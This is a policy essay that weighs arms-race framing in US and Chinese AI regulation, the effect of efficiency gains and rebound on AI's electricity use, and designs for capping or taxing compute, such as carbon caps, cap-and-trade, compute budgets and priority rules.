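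Abiri's evidence on whether rules slow companies is more mixed than he suggests. Firms that tested products in the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, received authorisation 40% faster than others. The US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a series of reforms. But both figures compare one kind of regulation with another, so neither shows that a regulated company is as fast as an unregulated one. He also offers, as early evidence from AI regulation, a survey in which 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main driver of growth, but that survey was about digital assets, mostly cryptocurrencies.

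His stronger evidence is Anu Bradford's finding that Europe's technology gap is due far more to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration than to digital regulation. He is also right that China has regulated its own companies. It had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025. But its security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE by about six months, which is nearly as long as the most generous estimate of the American lead.

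The same arithmetic applies to the American orders of 2026. If the lead is six and a half months, a 30-day review before release is about 15% of it, and a 90-day review is about 45%. If the lead is two months, a 90-day review is longer than the lead. These percentages overstate how much a review would reduce the lead, because a company can train its next model while the government tests the last one, and the country already has the model even if the public does not. Rules that delay training or construction are the ones that could substantially reduce a lead.

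Abiri borrows a timeline of security risks that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. He expects rapid deployment without safeguards to help attackers with hacking and propaganda in the near term. Later it would help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually it could produce systems that nobody controls. A short lead makes each of these risks worse because rivals soon have the same dangerous capability.

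Mythos partly supports him. Because of its hacking skills, an administration that disliked AI rules asked for early access on security grounds. But those skills are also an argument for developing models quickly and releasing them slowly. A few months' lead may be enough to repair many weaknesses before a rival can exploit them, provided that the leader holds the model back from general release in the meantime. Trump's draft order would have used advanced models to strengthen the defences of government systems, banks and hospitals.

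An earlier arms race suggests that a state under pressure can still set safety standards. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe how American nuclear engineers developed formal risk analysis during the Cold War. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most one death a year per 10,000 people exposed. He thought engineers should calculate the risks and society should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that today's AI companies do both, using the race as their excuse. They make the history sound better than it was, since the US government also exposed soldiers and civilians to fallout from its weapons tests. But the government did separate the people who built reactors from the people who decided how safe they had to be.

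### What would safety rules cost the American lead?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who takes superintelligence seriously and wants the United States to stay ahead, estimated how much safety rules would add to the cost of training AI. The main American bills of 2025 would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could cause mass casualties, and report the results. Two non-profit groups already ran similar tests, and he guessed their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company's tests. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% or less. People in AI laboratories told him that staff time and delays would raise the added cost to about 1%. He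 added another 1% for rules that campaigners might seek next, such as outside audits.

If rules raise the cost of training by a fraction c, a lead of L in compute shrinks to L / (1 + c). With c = 0.02, a tenfold lead falls to about 9.8, and the more recent sevenfold lead falls to about 6.9. Alexander's figures for the cost of training are guesses, but the result does not depend much on them. Even if GPT-6 had cost only $2.5 billion, the $25 million of tests would have been only 1% of that.

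Alexander compares the effect of safety rules on the US lead with the effect of chip exports. In the Institute for Progress's projections for 2026, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US government allowed large sales. Safety rules would have to raise the cost of training by 400% to cut a tenfold lead to a twofold one. Yet Sacks and others who warned that safety rules would hand victory to China also supported selling it chips. Soon after Alexander wrote, Trump approved the H200 sales in return for a 25% fee (Babic and Wong 2026), although the Chinese government has steered its companies away from the chips.

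Alexander's estimate is a good answer to people who oppose safety tests because of the race, but it doesn't help the case for limiting compute. A rule that halved American compute would halve the lead. Even freezing American compute at today's level would erase a sevenfold lead in less than three years if China's compute kept doubling every year. Alexander notes that most campaigners for a pause in AI development want one that binds China too.

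### Does the frame change decisions?

There is plenty of evidence that people who want weaker rules talk about a race, but much less that this talk changes what governments do. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies serve the country's values and interests, as one theme of the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses at the hearings often appealed to hostility between countries. This kind of analysis shows which arguments people made, but not whether any senator would have voted differently without them. No published experiment seems to have given officials or legislators the same proposal with and without arms-race language.

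Arms-race framing has had an uneven effect on actual decisions. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of large models, ran a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of the risk of their uses. A year later he signed a lighter transparency law, SB 53, despite similar objections. The Senate rejected the ban on state laws almost unanimously, and Trump signed an order close to the one he had postponed. Race language seems to work best when it supports what a government already wants, as it clearly did with data-centre permits under Trump.

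The careers of people who worked on export controls offer slightly better evidence that arms-race framing shaped policy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, traces the 2022 controls to two ideas, that governments can steer AI by controlling compute and that they should use "choke points" against rivals. Former staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group that had promoted a focus on China, took posts in the White House and the Commerce Department and worked on the controls. This is good reason to think their ideas helped shape the rules, although Washington had other reasons to distrust China by then.

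Arms-race framing may also affect China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Arbel and Tokson worry that such talk could push China into racing, as do Rendall and colleagues, and the same worry appears in the essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). In Richardson's terms, American talk would raise l, China's reaction to American compute. The evidence for this effect is limited to one conversation and a plausible argument.

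### The case for the frame

People who call AI competition a race can point to real conflict. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with helping to send Nvidia chips to China, which he denies. Washington accuses half a dozen Chinese companies of copying American models by training on those models' answers at industrial scale, and Beijing calls the accusation unfounded. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. A government would be careless to ignore these conflicts because the word "race" is imprecise.

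The frame has also produced restrictions, mainly the chip controls. Congress is considering a bipartisan bill to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which dislikes the result, observes that the race narrative also encourages the government to review and license American developers. If a technology decides the balance of power, the government has a reason not to leave it to private companies. Abiri's account of the frame as an excuse for deregulation describes Washington in 2025 better than Washington in 2026.

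The debate over data centres shows how the defence can go too far. AEI, a conservative American think tank, reports that Chinese users of OpenAI's tools generated social media posts claiming that data centres were raising electricity prices for ordinary families. Voters should know about this foreign interference, but the claim itself is open to reasonable dispute, since a market monitor has blamed data centres for part of the rise in wholesale prices. Doug Kelly, who runs the group that Meta funds, went further and said that Senator Bernie Sanders and others who call for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese campaign to stop the building. Anyone who proposes a limit on compute can expect the same accusation, whatever the merits of the limit.

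Still, fear of China might help build the register of chips that a limit on compute would need. To stop smuggling, a government has to know where advanced chips are, and Alexander points out that tags reporting a chip's location would also work for monitoring an international pause.

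## Can efficiency gains keep AI's resource use in check?

Between 2010 and 2018, the world's data centres increased their computing by about 550%, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to roughly 205 TWh. Even critics of the efficiency argument, such as Wiesner and colleagues, accept these figures. If efficiency gains could offset growth that well again, nobody would need to limit compute.

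Several changes made this possible. New servers did more work per watt. Virtualization, which lets one physical machine do the work of several, left fewer machines idle. Companies also moved their work from small server rooms to hyperscalers' data centres, which waste much less power on cooling. Engineers measure this waste by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 2, cooling and other overheads use as much electricity as the computers. The hyperscalers are now at about 1.1, so removing all the remaining overhead would save only about 9% of their electricity.

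That source of savings is nearly used up, but chips are still improving. The figures for 2010 to 2018 imply that electricity per unit of computing fell about 20% a year while computing grew 26% a year. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the average power per H100-equivalent of the AI chips sold fell by a third. Comparing one year of AI chip sales with eight years of servers of every kind is a limited test, but it gives no sign that efficiency gains have slowed. The big change is in demand, as the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year. Power per unit of computing would have to fall about 60% a year to keep each new batch of chips from drawing more power than the last.

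### When savings lead to more use

The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving that disappears because cheaper use leads to more use:

R = 1 − actual saving / expected saving

If a new boiler should save a household 1,000 kilowatt-hours of gas a year, but the family heats more rooms and saves only 700, the rebound, or share of the expected saving lost, is 30%. When the rebound exceeds 100%, the improvement increases total use. Economists call this backfire, or the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines made Britain burn more coal. In lighting, for example, a Babylonian oil lamp gave about 0.06 lumens per watt and a modern LED gives up to 110, and people have responded by lighting up whole cities, according to Mint's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong*. But the article also notes that rebounds are usually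 too small to cancel the saving.

The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that each task takes energy e and that its price is proportional to e. The number of tasks is then proportional to e^(−ε), and total energy, which is energy per task times the number of tasks, is proportional to

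e × e^(−ε) = e^(1−ε)

Halving the energy per task has these effects:

| Elasticity (ε) | Number of tasks | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | −50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | +41% | 183% |

The price of an AI task does not closely follow its energy use, because electricity costs much less than chips. If electricity were a tenth of the cost of a task, halving electricity use would lower the price by only 5%. Even with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, use would rise about 8% and total energy would still fall 46%. Better cooling saves only electricity, so it is unlikely to increase total energy use. A chip or algorithm that does the same task in half the time could increase it, because it halves the cost of the hardware as well as the electricity. Most recent gains are of this kind.

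### How strongly does demand for AI respond to price?

The formula needs an elasticity for all AI use over several years, which nobody has measured. The closest substitutes are estimates from cloud computing and from language models sold by the token.

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects the cloud estimates. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) and *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues, 2026) study OpenRouter, a service that sells developers access to hundreds of models. Anthropic examined a million records of business customers using Claude in August 2025.

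| Source | Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Study of Amazon's cloud in 2013, cited by Hull and Sattath | Early demand for rented servers | 1.2 |
| Two recent cloud studies, cited by Hull and Sattath | Demand for types of rented server | About 0.5 to 0.94 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Companies that sell the same AI model | 1.11 |
| Aubakirova and colleagues | Cheaper and dearer AI models | 0.05 to 0.07 |
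| Anthropic | Cheaper and dearer tasks | 0.29 |

The lowest figure is almost certainly too low, because better models cost more and also attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Anthropic compared otherwise similar tasks and found that businesses used Claude 0.29% less for tasks that cost 1% more. It called this result preliminary, and the comparison shows which tasks customers choose rather than how much AI they would buy if everything became cheaper.

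Demirer and colleagues handled quality better. Several companies often sell access to the same open-weight model, so differences in their prices don't reflect differences in the model's quality. The researchers compared daily sales across these companies, controlling for speed and lasting differences between sellers. Their elasticity of 1.11 looks like a slight backfire, but it probably overstates the response of the whole market, because a developer who moves to a cheaper seller adds to that seller's total without using any more AI. They concluded that the Jevons paradox was unlikely in the short run, but left open whether firms that take years to adopt AI would respond more strongly.

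Market data from 2026 look more like backfire, at least at first. OpenRouter's token use grew 44-fold during the year while spending grew 7.6-fold, according to a MarketWatch story that the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 summarises in *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026). This implies that the average price per token fell by about 83%. If the lower price had caused all the growth, the elasticity would be about 2.2. But better models and new customers would have increased use even at constant prices, so the true figure must be lower. OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 early in the fourth.

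Businesses also seem to have become more careful about spending on AI. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although token prices had dropped more than 90% since 2023. It quoted an economist who called this the Jevons paradox in action. In September, however, Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that the price American businesses paid per token had fallen 41% since March. The top 1% of spenders also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. One month of data is weak evidence, but if spending keeps falling along with prices, the price elasticity of demand is below one.

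*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports an elasticity above one after a 50% price cut, but both the price cut and the customers were simulated. The paper is therefore not useful as evidence here, though it is sometimes useful for theory.

On the better estimates, from 0.5 to 1.11, halving the energy per task would have an effect on total energy use between a 29% cut and an 8% rise. These estimates cover customers who pay for what they use, but not the decisions of companies that give AI away. Gujral and colleagues give the example of a search engine that makes AI answers the default. Its users pay nothing, but cheaper answers let the company afford the change, and every ordinary search then takes more computing.

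### Does reasoning remove the ceiling on demand?

Wiesner and colleagues think demand for computing will not level off as it did in the 2010s. Search, social media and video streaming eventually ran into limits on human attention, and efficiency could then catch up. Reasoning models have no such limit, because a model can always use extra computing to explore more lines of reasoning and drop the bad ones. Even if hardware became ten times as efficient and software a thousand times, the researchers expect developers to put the gains toward deeper reasoning and wider use.

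*The AI Arms Race and the Case for Sufficiency-Based Limits on Compute* also argues that efficiency is approaching physical limits. This is true of power usage effectiveness (PUE), but the evidence that computing itself is near a limit is weak. According to S&P Global's *AI won't solve its own energy problem* (2026), Google reports that the energy Gemini needs to answer a text prompt fell 33-fold over the year to May 2025, and the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in the main training run has halved about every eight months since 2012. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that current hardware uses 10^19 to 10^20 times the thermodynamic minimum energy. That figure probably compares the energy used to produce a token with the least energy needed to record it. No practical chip will come close to that minimum, because choosing the token takes a huge amount of arithmetic, but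 basic physics will not stop progress soon.

The claim about demand is stronger, but it does not follow just because more computing improves performance. Wiesner and colleagues themselves write that performance scales with "exponential compute investments". If each equal step in quality takes ten times as much computing, the fifth step takes 10,000 times as much as the first. Customers will pay for that step only if it is worth the price to them. A model could therefore keep improving forever while demand for the improvements levelled off.

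Many customers already use models less capable than the best available. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, nine tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored about 0.6 or less on an index of AI ability, while the best model scored above 0.7. Users paid about 17 cents per million input tokens for translation, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization, because a cheap model translates well enough. In Ramp's data, the most advanced models' share of business use fell from 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September.

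However, the quality people consider good enough keeps rising. The typical token on OpenRouter came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price people paid per token stayed roughly the same because they kept moving to better models. This resembles what Wiesner and colleagues describe, although a constant price may not mean constant energy use.

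AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision, also weaken the limit that human attention places on demand. One person can watch only one film at a time but can leave twenty agents running overnight. Agents cost money, so budgets can still limit their use. Anthropic (2026) reports that the number of tokens a piece of work consumes rises with its estimated value. This suggests that demand is limited by how much valuable work AI can do, which could be a great deal.

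### Did DeepSeek cause a rebound?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and had cost far less to develop. American technology shares fell. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, posted "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" (Diab, 2025, *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative*). Microsoft sells computing, so it would benefit from that growth.

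Bakhtiarifard and colleagues treat DeepSeek as a clear case of rebound at two levels. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, an eleventh of what the comparable Llama 3.1 needed. The low cost attracted users, and DeepSeek's popularity rose 2,800%. The efficiency also encouraged a move to reasoning models, which write about ten hidden tokens for each visible one. If energy per token falls by 90% but the number of tokens grows tenfold, total energy stays the same.

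The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that rebound happened. A 2,800% rise in the popularity of one new product that started from a low base may include many people who switched from another chatbot. DeepSeek may well have sped up the trend towards reasoning models, but it can't have started it, because OpenAI had released o1 four months earlier. A reasoning model also gives a better answer than the model it replaces, so some of the extra energy goes into providing a different service.

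Showing a rebound would require an estimate of how much AI people would have used if prices had not fallen. Demirer and colleagues come closer to this by tracking use before and after new models appeared. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of its time, gained users almost one for one as its predecessor lost them. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the best, and total use on OpenRouter seemed to grow with it while rival models lost little. A rebound should produce this pattern, although some of these customers may have moved work from other platforms. DeepSeek's traffic may reflect the same effect. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of it, and many people would probably not pay much for those.

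Even a full rebound would explain only part of the growth in compute. At an elasticity of one, the yearly 30% gain in computing per dollar would raise the amount of computing sold by 30% a year, but that amount is growing by about 150%. Cheaper software adds something, and the rest comes from better models, new products and investors' money. The distinction matters for policy because a more efficient chip saves no electricity if rebound is complete, but saves a lot compared with a less efficient chip if demand would have grown anyway, even though total use still rises.

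### Five tests for an efficiency claim

Gujral and colleagues propose five tests for claims that efficiency makes data centres sustainable, and they illustrate the metric test with Google's 2025 environmental report. The table applies all five tests to that report, using their findings where available.

| Test | Question | Google's report |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Does the claim concern totals, or only use per unit? | Fails. Google gets over six times as much computing from each unit of electricity as five years earlier, but its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 |
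| Boundary | What does the claim count? | Fails. It does not fully account for the burdens of making equipment and of the supply chain |
| Reinvestment | What happens to the savings? | No verdict from Gujral and colleagues |
| Burden shifting | Has the harm fallen, or only moved? | No verdict from Gujral and colleagues |
| Governance | Does anything binding turn savings into lower totals? | Fails. Google makes no commitment to restrain growth driven by AI |

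Google's two figures give a rough estimate of reinvestment. A sixfold efficiency gain in five years averages about 43% a year. If 2024 was a typical year, the 27% rise in electricity use means Google did about 80% more computing than in 2023 (1.27 × 1.43 ≈ 1.8). Without that year's efficiency gain, electricity use would also have risen by about 80%, so efficiency prevented roughly two thirds of the increase. The report cannot show how much of the extra computing happened because computing had become cheaper, so it neither passes nor clearly fails the test.

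The researchers use Microsoft as their example of burden shifting. The company's emissions from its own fuel and purchased electricity fell, but its total emissions, which include those of its suppliers, rose as it expanded cloud computing and AI.

The tests distinguish well between a true statement about efficiency and a sustainability claim that does not follow from it. Gujral and colleagues say that a claim that fails the burden-shifting and governance tests "begins to function as greenwashing" if the company still presents itself as sustainable. They add that they are not judging anyone's motives.

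The metric test can give the wrong answer when applied to a single company, though. In the 2010s, a hyperscaler that took over work from wasteful server rooms would have failed because its electricity use rose every year, even though the shift helped keep the sector's global total nearly flat. The test works better for the whole sector, where moving work from one company to another cancels out. Today the sector's total is rising too, so Google could not use this defence.

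The governance test is also more demanding than the others. A sector that reduced its resource use for years because demand levelled off, without a binding rule, would still fail. This makes the test a poor way to find out whether resource use is falling, though it may be the right standard for a government deciding whether to approve a gas plant that will run for decades.

### Forecasts that resource use will level off

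Patterson and colleagues forecast in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training would plateau and then shrink with best practices such as efficient models and hardware, and they documented large savings from these practices. But the compute used in the largest language model training runs has since grown four- to fivefold a year, and the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year up to 2025. Emissions could have stayed level only if the carbon emitted per unit of electricity had roughly halved every year, which it did not. The forecast has so far not come true for the largest runs, and developers do not publish enough data to check it for all training.

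The forecast also covered only training, which is a shrinking share of AI's electricity use. An estimate in *Photons = Tokens* attributes 60–70% of that use in 2024 to inference, up from about a third a year earlier. The jump is so large that it may partly reflect different ways of counting. Still, even if electricity use for training stopped growing, AI's total would keep rising as long as people used the models more.

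The IEA is more cautious. Its *Energy and AI* (2025) includes a high-efficiency case, in which hardware, software and operations improve faster than in its main forecast, and a "headwinds" case, in which AI spreads more slowly. Gujral and colleagues object that neither case includes a rule to bring it about. This is a little unfair, since a scenario only explores what would follow from its assumptions. Their more important point is that in almost all plausible scenarios, data centres use far more electricity in 2030 than they did in 2020. Faster efficiency gains would slow this growth but not stop it.

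S&P Global questions whether AI's total energy use is the right measure, because AI could save energy elsewhere, for example by helping to run factories and power grids. Its net effect is the energy it uses minus the energy it saves. S&P Global says it does not know whether those savings will come fast enough or in the right places. Like any other savings, they are also subject to rebound.

The more demand responds to price, the harder it would be for efficiency alone to stop electricity use from growing. The IEA expects data centres' electricity use to roughly double by 2030. If prices followed energy use, cancelling that growth would require energy per task to fall by a factor of 2^(1/(1−ε)) beyond what the IEA already assumes, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. That factor is about 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.29, 4 at 0.5 and about 1,000 at 0.9. At an elasticity of one or more, no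 improvement would be enough unless something else, such as a tax or a cap, stopped the savings from leading to more use.

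## What would sufficiency-based limits on compute look like?

If customers respond to cheaper computing by buying proportionally more of it, efficiency gains cannot hold data centres' electricity use steady, so some other measure has to control total use. Proponents of limits have suggested several designs, which differ in what they restrict and who would have to enforce them.

| Design | What it restricts | Who would set it | How officials would measure it |
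|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon or electricity cap | Tonnes of carbon dioxide or kilowatt-hours in a year | National government | Electricity meters, plus the carbon content of the power |
| Capacity cap | Megawatts of data centres that may connect | Grid operator or planning authority | Grid contracts and building permits |
| Compute budget | Chip-hours that a person or institution may use | Government, university or research funder | Usage logs |
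| Tax | Nothing directly, but it raises the price of each kilowatt-hour, tonne or token | Any government with tax powers | Meters or sales records |
| Approval rule | Which sites companies may build | Permitting agency | Evidence from the builder |
| Priority rule | Less important uses during a shortage | Regulator or data-centre operator | A classification of computing jobs |
| Hardware rule | Purchases of new chips and servers | Regulator or large buyer | Age and use of existing equipment |

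### Caps and taxes

Under a cap, a government limits the total electricity data centres may use and gives out or sells permits for that amount. If demand grows, the permits become more expensive but total use doesn't rise. Under a tax, companies pay a fixed amount on top of the price and decide how much to use, so total use grows with demand. Wiesner and colleagues think a high enough tax would work about as well as a cap, but that only a cap guarantees the result "by definition". That guarantee still depends on the cap covering everything that matters and being enforced.

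A tax on data centres' electricity would need to be high to limit compute for long. Hebous and Vernon-Lin proposed $0.052 per kilowatt-hour, according to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026). At xAI's Colossus 2, each H100-equivalent cost about $32,000 and draws about 850 watts, or some 7,400 kilowatt-hours a year if it runs continuously. The tax would therefore come to about $390 a year, which is 6% of the yearly capital cost if the owner spreads the purchase over five years. If a 1% rise in price cuts use by about 1%, which is near the top of the better estimates, the tax would reduce use by roughly 6%. Data centres' electricity use grew 17% in 2025, and at that rate it would make up the reduction in less than five months.

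A government could set the tax higher, but it would need to know how strongly demand responds to price. To cancel one year's growth of 17%, the price of computing would have to rise by 17% if the price elasticity of demand is 1, by 37% if it is 0.5 and by about 72% if it is 0.29. The price would have to rise again the next year. Under a cap, misjudging demand affects the price instead of the quantity, and permits may cost companies far more than anyone intended.

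The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that whether a tax or a cap is better depends on which mistake does more harm. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm as the tonne before it, so a carbon tax set slightly too low is not a disaster. On a grid close to its limit, a little more demand can cause a blackout, which is a good reason to cap demand. This suggests taxing carbon nationally and capping grid connections locally, although hardly anyone in this debate has proposed that combination.

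### Caps on carbon, electricity and capacity

The Copenhagen group's carbon cap would let companies build as long as their total emissions stayed within a legal limit. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues estimate that using 945 TWh, an earlier IEA projection for data centres in 2030, would cause about 447 million tonnes of emissions at the world's present average of roughly 470 grams per kilowatt-hour. At 100 grams per kilowatt-hour, a cap at that level would allow nearly 4,500 TWh. A carbon cap therefore limits compute only while clean electricity is scarce.

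A cap on emissions would also allow more pollution than it appeared to if it accepted renewable energy certificates or offsets. Companies have bought these to call their training runs carbon-neutral, but Bakhtiarifard and colleagues point to evidence that carbon credits seldom deliver the promised reductions. Regulators would have to count the emissions of the power stations supplying each site.

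An electricity cap is simpler to check because meters already exist. It treats wind-powered and gas-powered sites the same, which is reasonable if the aim is to protect the grid but unfair if it is to protect the climate. Computing could still grow under the cap. If the power that new AI chips use per unit of computing kept falling by a third a year, as it recently has, and owners replaced their old chips, the same electricity supply would support about 50% more computing each year.

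Grid meters don't measure electricity from gas turbines that a company runs on its own land. One of seven data-centre laws that California's governor signed in September 2026 would help fill this gap. It makes operators report electricity use, water use, on-site generation and fuel to the state, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026). None of the seven laws caps anything, but a cap would need these figures.

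Efficiency ratios are the wrong measure for limiting demand, because they can improve while demand rises. The EU makes data-centre operators report power usage effectiveness (PUE) and a similar ratio for water. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) argues that these ratios favour larger sites. Suppose a site has 10 MW of computing equipment and uses 3 MW for cooling and other overheads, a PUE of 1.3. If the owner doubles the equipment and overheads rise only to 5 MW, the PUE improves to 1.25 while total demand rises from 13 MW to 25 MW. If the owner instead switches off half the equipment and overheads fall to 2 MW, demand drops to 7 MW but the PUE worsens to 1.4. In EU data cited in the paper, the average PUE was 1.36, but sites above 10 MW averaged about 1.21. The paper does not propose a cap. It recommends that operators disclose trade-offs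 between energy and water, and that regulators compare efficiency gains with a baseline that accounts for local water shortages.

A capacity cap limits megawatts instead of megawatt-hours, so officials can apply it before anything is built. Its weakness is that builders can stay just below the threshold. If a rule covers sites of 50 MW or more, they have a reason to propose 49 MW, and a 50 MW site with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2 could already hold more than 50,000 H100-equivalents. New York's moratorium bill addresses part of this problem by counting all facilities under common ownership or control at one site as a single data centre, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. A company could still avoid the threshold by spreading its buildings over several towns.

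### A cap-and-trade scheme that does not fix the total

Bornstein and Bedi have worked out a tradable scheme for AI in some detail. Governments that run such schemes for pollution usually give out the first allowances free, in one of two ways. Under grandfathering, company i receives

A = γH

where H is its past emissions and γ is a number below one that shrinks the allowance over time. Under benchmarking it receives

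A = O × B × C

where O is its output, B is the emissions that an efficient producer would need per unit of output, and C is an adjustment that regulators can use to reward clean power or punish violations.

Bornstein and Bedi choose benchmarking. They would measure a company's output in arithmetic operations and set the benchmark as the power needed per operation. Companies that beat the benchmark could sell their spare allowances, and the researchers hope this would bring money to small, efficient firms. The scheme would cover only customers' use of models, because they fear that a cap on all computing for AI development would be "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

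In their model a company chooses its amount of computing, x, to maximise −x^(−k) − ax. The first term represents the errors its AI makes, which shrink as x grows, and a is the cost of each operation. The best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

With tradable allowances at a price b per operation, it becomes

x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1))

which is always smaller. If k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, computing falls from 10 units to about 7.

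The second formula does not include the number of allowances, since a company that receives more of them sells more of them. The whole reduction comes from the price b, which the model takes as given, and a tax of b would have the same effect. In a real market, the price would depend on how scarce allowances were, and benchmarking makes them less scarce whenever companies compute more.

The problem becomes clearer if the allowances follow current use. Suppose a company receives enough to cover a fraction r of its operations. It then pays b only on the rest, and its best choice is

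x = (k/(a + b(1−r)))^(1/(k+1))

A company exactly at the benchmark has r = 1, so it goes back to 10 units, the amount it would choose without the scheme. One that is 1.5 times as efficient as the benchmark has r = 1.5 and chooses about 14. The EU's carbon market bases allowances on a two-year average of output, which would delay this effect without removing it.

So the scheme mainly rewards efficiency, which is the researchers' stated purpose. To turn it into a sufficiency limit, a government would have to issue a fixed number of allowances each year, by auction or grandfathering. Bornstein and Bedi avoid this because they expect companies that have to pay for allowances to move abroad.

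### Budgets, approvals, priorities and hardware

Compute budgets already exist in universities, where researchers apply for a fixed number of hours on a shared supercomputer. Wiesner and colleagues would extend the idea to institutions generally and even to individuals. Compute use is easy to measure on a single machine. The workshop volume edited by Ezeani and colleagues describes a dashboard that shows researchers the energy use and carbon emissions of their own jobs, and a trial in at least six research organisations will test whether this changes their behaviour. A personal budget for commercial AI would be much harder to run. People can open accounts with several providers, so the government would have to track everyone's use across all of them, and many people would object to that more than to a tax.

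Under Gujral and colleagues' approval rule, anyone who wants to expand data centres must show that expansion "reduces, rather than merely redistributes or defers, absolute burdens". Taken literally, this would block almost every new site, because a new data centre nearly always increases electricity use. A site could pass only if its owner closed something more wasteful elsewhere. But Gujral and colleagues also accept measures that keep new demand within local limits on energy, water and health, a much weaker standard that a planning authority could apply.

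Pennsylvania has adopted something closer to the weaker standard. According to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), developers there must fund their own energy infrastructure, meet binding environmental standards and obtain the local government's consent before the state issues permits. These rules protect neighbours, but agencies approve sites one at a time, so a hundred data centres that each meet the conditions can together use more electricity than anyone would have approved. The developer also supplies most of the evidence and knows far more than the agency about how it will use the site.

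Priority rules determine which uses of compute come first in a shortage. Gujral and colleagues would put scientific, climate-related, accessibility and reliability-critical work ahead of speculative uses and products designed to hold people's attention. Wiesner and colleagues would restrict heavy reasoning models even when there is no shortage, allowing them for cancer research or climate modelling but not for holiday planning, personalised advertising or entertainment.

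Sorting compute by use is difficult because the same chips, and often the same model, do all of these jobs. An operator would have to inspect its customers' work to tell a biologist's question from an advertiser's. Someone would also have to rank the uses, and many people value entertainment. Sorting whole buildings is easier, and New York's moratorium does this by exempting data centres whose main purpose is manufacturing, medical care or education.

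Hardware rules would require companies to justify new equipment, given how fully they use what they have and the minerals, manufacturing emissions and electronic waste involved. But old chips use more electricity for the same work. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that manufacturing and construction cause 20–30% of the lifetime emissions of AI hardware. If the share is 25% and a chip lasts five years, then out of every 100 units of emissions, 25 come from making the chip and 15 from each year of running it. A replacement that does the same work with a third less power saves 5 units a year, so it takes five years to offset the emissions from making it. One that uses half the power takes a little over three years. Both take longer on a clean grid. A blanket rule against early replacement would therefore sometimes raise emissions, and a better rule would take into account where the chip runs.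 At present, companies mostly add new chips without retiring old ones, so these savings don't occur.

### How much is enough?

All of these designs need a numerical limit. One way to set it is to combine a ceiling that protects the environment, a floor that guarantees everyone some access to compute, and a rule for sharing the rest.

A ceiling on compute could be based on a national carbon budget or on local conditions, such as how much power a grid can deliver on its worst winter evening or how much water a river can spare. Local ceilings are easier to defend because engineers can measure the conditions behind them. A global ceiling requires a political choice about how much of the world's remaining carbon budget should go to AI rather than to, say, cement or flying.

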